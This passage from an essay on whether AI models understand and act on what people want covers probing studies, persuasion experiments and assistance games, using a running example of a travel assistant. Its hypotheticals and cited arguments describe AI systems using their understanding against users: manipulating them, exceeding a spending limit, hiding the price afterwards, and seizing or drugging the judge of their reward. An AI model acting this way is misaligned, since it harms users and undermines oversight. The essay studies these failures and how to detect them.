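| Kwon | Partly: about the user | No: one pair of wishes at a time | Partly: new wordings and objects | Partly: in three of six models |
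| Wu and Shi | Partly: about a character | Partly: four motives, which steering mixes | Partly: from everyday events to a clinic | Partly |

None of these studies gave a model an aim that conflicted with the person's. Kwon did check that the probe wasn't just detecting what the model was about to do. The direction for the person's wish was almost unrelated to the direction for whether the reply offered feedback, with a similarity of 0.09–0.13 (0 is unrelated and 1 is identical).

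The second condition is the furthest from being met. Wu and Shi's probes distinguish motives, but pushing Gemma towards a wish to harm also raised its ratings for self-interest and even for concern for others. None of the studies looked for one person's belief, desire and reason together and then changed one while leaving the others alone.

Researchers could do that by giving a model the stories of the two Anas, the promise-keeper and the anxious flyer, and finding the activations that differ. When the app adds the overnight train, the model should recommend it only to the anxious flyer. If the researchers then copied the activations for the promise into the anxious flyer's run, the model should recommend the direct flight instead. It should still answer that she dreads take-offs and likes a cheap ticket.

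### How the methods can mislead

Controls rule out only the surface cues that researchers think of. In a version of Kwon's test with obviously different wordings, the probe reached 100% accuracy as early as layer 6. When the wordings were more varied and the probe was tested on ones it had not seen, its accuracy was 74% at that layer and reached 100% only in much later layers. The first result alone would have made a difference in vocabulary look like evidence that the model understood what people want.

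A probing method can also prompt the inference it is meant to detect. Chen, Wu and colleagues added the words "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation before reading the user's age, and the model may have worked out the age only because of those words. Their second set of probes read the user's last message with nothing added and was still right 91–96% of the time, which partly answers this objection.

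Interventions can create behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. When Kwon steered models towards giving recognition, the models also withheld criticism from people who had asked for it. The share of these people who got feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon interprets this as the represented wish for recognition overriding the request, but a model that respected what each person wanted would have given them the criticism. In a related test, on whether someone wanted support or practical help, steering along random directions changed the replies about as much as steering along the probe's direction. The concern about creating new behaviour applies less to patching, because the copied activations come from the model's normal processing of another story, though the combination is still artificial.

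Results from small models may not hold for large ones. The lookback mechanism has the best evidence of holding across sizes, since Prakash and colleagues also report it in models with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters. The failure to act on a represented wish may be less common in larger models. Kwon found it clearly in only three models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though two other models in that range did not show it.

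Four recent Claude models attributed much the same motives to the doctor as Gemma did, but Wu and Shi couldn't check whether they used the same internal process. A larger model might represent different reasons more distinctly, or in a form that no linear probe can read. Many commercial assistants use closed models, and only the companies that run those models, or people they give access to, can find out.

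## Understanding what people want and acting on it

Suppose an airline runs Ana's assistant. From her messages, the assistant works out that she has promised to be with her father by Saturday morning and will pay almost anything to get there, so it raises the price of the direct flight. Its representation of her aim is accurate, separate from its own aims, and guides what it does. The assistant therefore understands this part of her life by the working standard, even though it uses that understanding against her.

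### Knowing without caring

David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related point about AI in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. An accurate model of what Ana wants is a set of beliefs about her.
2. Beliefs do not by themselves supply aims. They only guide a system towards whatever it already aims at.
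3. The same accurate beliefs about Ana can therefore serve many different aims, including some that conflict with hers.
4. So a system may know exactly what she meant and pursue something else.

MIRI's technical agenda compares an AI system that understands what people want, but doesn't adopt their goals, to people who learn about evolution. People who find out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then decide that contraceptives are wrong.

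In another example, from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, programmers give a very intelligent system the goal of making people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. According to a summary of his view in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the system would understand people's protests and even see that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but this would not change what it did.

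Programmers could try to fix this by telling the machine to adopt the goal they meant once it is clever enough to work out what that was. Bensinger argues that they must first write this instruction in terms the machine can already use. If they get those terms slightly wrong, the machine may later understand the goal they meant but will have no reason to prefer it.

The argument shows that a system can know what people want without caring about it, but not how often this happens. Bensinger imagined programmers writing a machine's goal explicitly, whereas companies train language models on text and then on examples and ratings of good replies. Developers don't store such a model's beliefs and aims separately. Training may shape the model's understanding of what users want and its tendency to act on that understanding at the same time. The four steps can't establish whether the model will still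 act on that understanding in new situations, which is an empirical question.

### Persuasion

Skilled manipulators understand people without wishing them well. A swindler who sells fake cures to the families of sick people has to know what they hope for and what would make them suspicious. If Ana's assistant can find out what matters to her, it can also find out what would persuade her to buy something she doesn't need.

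Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, to measure how persuasive current AI models are. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

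The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, each a semifinalist or better in a leading international contest. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table gives the change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
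| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed, its lead over these coached debaters disappeared.

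This suggests that the AI won largely by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across the groups of persuaders, the change in opinion closely tracked the number of claims, more closely than it tracked the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The limit lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but it lowered their sense of being understood less, by about 7 points.

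Hackenburg and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the AI understood the people it persuaded. The researchers had told it to provide information, and a large number of facts can persuade someone even if the persuader never learns their reasons. People beat o1-preview in Moore and colleagues' game, where players had to find out what the target wanted, though that model is now old. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are worrying for anyone who hoped that a machine would have to understand people well before it could sway them.

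In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

Persuading someone to give to charity isn't exploiting them, and accurate information can help people decide what they want. The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. But an assistant that sells Ana a non-refundable ticket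 only needs to persuade her for a few minutes.

In all four experiments, the models worked towards an outcome the researchers had chosen, regardless of what the participants wanted. An airline could likewise instruct an assistant to sell overnight flights, and the assistant could be just as warm and informative.

### Have language models removed part of the problem?

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can describe. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user defines the goal as getting her as far as possible from the building's centre. The device achieves this by exploding the gas main, which throws her body into the air. If the user adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her alive, unhurt and not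 terrified, and would have accepted the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything a person would use to judge the result.

Modern language models seem to handle such requests sensibly. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this removes a difficulty MIRI's writers expected. He separates three achievements:

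- A system can *understand* what people value, though it may lie about it or stay silent.
- People can have a usable *function* that tells them how good any outcome is. MIRI's writers called the task of producing one the value identification problem.
- A system can *care* about what the function measures, in the sense of trying to bring it about.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 made a lot of progress on the second. When people asked it whether an outcome was good, its answer was usually about as reasonable as an ordinary person's. He doesn't claim that it cared about people. He argues that MIRI's writers had expected both the second and the third to be hard. In 2016, MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". A year after his original post, Barnett put more weight on behaviour, saying that language models usually do what users mean and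 don't pursue the literal wording to an absurd extreme.

The MIRI writers replied that he had misidentified the difficulty. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky denied ever claiming that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand or predict human values, and said his parable was about how much information a machine's goal would have to contain. Soares recalled that people had always expected an AI system to be able to work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and observing some of them, and that the hard part was making it care. Bensinger did concede that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early.

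Yudkowsky also objected that nobody can simply connect a function to a machine, because something physical has to do the evaluating. If a person does it by pressing a button, the machine may gain more by drugging the person or seizing the button than by doing good work. Barnett answered that judging work is usually easier than doing it, and that people can use other AI tools to help keep control of the judging.

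The quality of a judge also matters more when a system searches harder for plans the judge will approve. Suppose Ana's assistant uses a language model to score travel plans, and the model badly overrates one plan in 10,000. If the assistant considers five plans, there is about a 0.05% chance that any of them is badly overrated. If it considers 100,000, about ten will be, and if it picks the plan with the highest score, it will probably pick one of those. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions are evidence that it can judge plans well enough for the first search, but not for the second.

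Barnett is right that a model people can consult for judgments is more useful than one whose knowledge they can't access. Developers can now describe a goal as "what Ana meant", and a model can apply that description to cases the developers never considered. This makes the right goal much easier to state. But Barnett accepts that a system might not adopt that goal, so the argument for separating understanding what people want from acting on it still holds.

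### Can anyone grasp a reason and feel nothing?

Some philosophers would challenge the second step of the separation. They hold *motivational internalism*, the view that judging oneself to have a reason to do something already involves some inclination to do it. If Ana said that she ought to visit her father but that this had no bearing on what she would do, we might wonder whether she knew what "ought" meant. Something similar may hold for other people's reasons if, as Grimm thinks, understanding people involves seeing their aims as worth pursuing. An assistant that fully understood why the promise matters would then already have some inclination to help her keep it.

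But Ana's reasons don't automatically give the assistant a reason to act. A chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to move his threatened queen, and still hope he doesn't notice the threat. To show that the assistant has a reason to help Ana, an internalist needs the further premise that what gives one person a reason also gives others a reason to help. Thomas Nagel defended something like this. He argued that if pain is bad, it is bad whoever feels it, so everyone has some reason to relieve it. A swindler who rejects this may be mistaken about reasons, but can still defraud people successfully.

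People can also recognize that they have a reason to do something without being motivated to do it. Michael Stocker pointed out that someone who is exhausted or in despair may see that something would be good and have no desire to pursue it. Internalists usually reply that recognizing a reason motivates only people who are rational or in a normal state of mind. That reply doesn't help Ana much, because nobody knows whether her assistant would count as either. Even if the assistant had some motivation, a stronger aim could outweigh it, as the swindler's greed may outweigh pity.

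An internalist could still insist that the swindler doesn't *really* understand the families. We would then need another word for whatever lets the swindler predict what they will believe and pay.

A weaker version of the idea may hold for language models. People mostly write about promises as things to keep, so a model that has learned from their writing to recognize promises may also have learned to help people keep them. This tendency would come from its training, though, and training it on the messages of successful swindlers could produce the opposite tendency.

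### Giving a machine a reason to ask

If understanding what people want doesn't give a machine the right aim, designers can try to build in an aim that makes that understanding useful. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of this, now called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act together, and both are scored by the person's reward. Only the person knows at first what that reward is, and the machine learns about it from what the person does.

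Quanta Magazine explains a simple version, the off-switch game, with a robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet, who can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose that every value in the range is equally likely, and that Harriet knows what she wants. There is a 60% chance that she would like the room, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she stops the booking and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking. More generally, if U is what the action is worth to the person,

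E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the machine considers possible. The left side is the value of asking and the right side is the value of the better choice without asking. Robbie has no separate rule that tells it to obey. It defers because Harriet has information about the one thing it is trying to achieve.

Scott Niekum's lab at the University of Texas at Austin has applied a related idea to a real robot. When the robot sees someone put a fork to the left of a plate, it can't yet tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or at that spot on the table. The researchers want such robots to measure this uncertainty so the robots can tell when it is safe to act.

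An assistant's reason to ask depends on its uncertainty, and it can become certain when it shouldn't. If Ana has booked the cheapest fare on her last twenty trips, her assistant may become certain that she wants it again. It would then calculate that asking achieves nothing, and if interrupting her has even a small downside, it will buy the overnight flight without asking. This does no harm when the certainty is justified, but if the assistant's list of possible aims doesn't account for a sick father, it can't tell that its certainty is unjustified.

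The motive can also fail if the machine has the wrong idea of how reliable the person is. Return to Robbie, and suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the room is worth to her. A wrong answer blocks a good room or accepts a bad one. There is a 40% chance that the room is bad, and a bad room is worth −20 on average, so if she were always wrong, asking would be worth −8. The value of asking is therefore

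18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This falls below 10 when e is more than about 0.31. If Harriet is wrong only 5% of the time, asking is worth 16.7. But if Robbie thinks she is wrong 35% of the time, it will value asking at 8.9 and book the room without asking, because it expects that to serve her better. An assistant that misread Ana's expensive tickets as mistakes might overrule her in the same way. Behaviour alone can't show which of a person's choices are mistakes, so the estimate of e depends partly on an assumption.

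Asking doesn't guarantee deference either. "Only one seat left on the direct flight, shall I take it?" invites a different answer from "Do you need to be there by a certain time?" An assistant that served her would ask the second question, while one that aimed only to get her permission might ask the first, or gradually change what she wants.

Russell says two further difficulties are that people are far from rational and that their preferences change. Quanta Magazine adds that a machine might faithfully serve someone with bad aims, or might be too uncertain to be any help.

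Assistance games don't refute the argument for separation, because they assume the step in doubt, which is that the machine will serve the person. Its designers stipulate that the person's reward is its only objective. The mathematics shows what would follow if a machine had that objective, but not how to give it to a neural network or how to check that training has produced it rather than, say, the objective of getting good ratings.

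### Misreading or disregard?

Suppose Ana tells her assistant to ask before it spends more than €200, and it buys the direct flight for €310 without asking. It may have misread her, perhaps thinking the limit covered only hotels. It may have understood the limit but failed to apply it, as models in SimpleToM inferred what Mary knew and then ignored it. Or it may have understood the limit and exceeded it because its training rewarded completed bookings. Ana loses the same amount of control over her money in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer wording would help if the assistant misread her, but if it disregarded the limit, it needs different training or a bank card that declines the payment.

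A record of the purchase can't separate these explanations. Repeating the situation with one thing changed at a time could.

| What the researchers do | If it misread the limit | If it failed to apply the limit | If it disregarded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it separately what the limit covers | Gives a wrong answer | Gives the right answer | Gives the right answer, unless it is hiding what it knows |
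| State exactly what the limit covers | Stops overspending | May still overspend | Still overspends |
| Remind it of the limit just before it pays | May still overspend, if the reminder only repeats the words | Usually stops | Still overspends, unless it takes the reminder as a sign that someone is watching |
| Make a completed booking no more rewarding than a question | Still overspends | Still overspends | Stops, or overspends less |

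The test in the last row is the most informative because it changes the assistant's reward but not its information. If overspending rises and falls with the reward for completed bookings while the assistant still describes the limit correctly, misreading is a poor explanation. The researchers would have to change the reward during training, or compare versions of the model trained with different rewards, because telling the assistant that bookings no longer count might not change a habit it has already learned.

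Kwon's experiments tested something like the reminder. An explicit instruction corrected most of the cases in which Qwen2.5-3B ignored a wish for recognition, so these cases look more like failures to apply what the model represented than signs of a competing aim.

The assistant's later behavior is also evidence. If it tells Ana straight away that it spent €310, it may not have realized that she would object. If it leaves the price out of its summary only when the price is over the limit, it seems to have represented her objection and acted to avoid it. Its own explanation is weaker evidence. An assistant that writes "I thought the limit was for hotels" may be reporting a misreading or, like the shoppers who praised identical stockings, giving a plausible reason afterwards.

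Researchers with access to the model's activations could check whether the assistant represents the limit as "€200, all purchases" when it pays, and then replace that representation with "€400, all purchases". If the assistant originally considered asking before paying €310 but now pays without considering it, the limit was affecting its decision and something else outweighed it. If nothing changes, the assistant may have represented the limit without using it, or the researchers may have altered the wrong activations.

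A transcript alone therefore wouldn't be enough for outsiders to tell whether the system misunderstood what people wanted or understood and disregarded it. They would also need the system's instructions, many repeated runs that vary the limit and the reward separately, and some account of what its training rewarded. The company that built the system has most of this.
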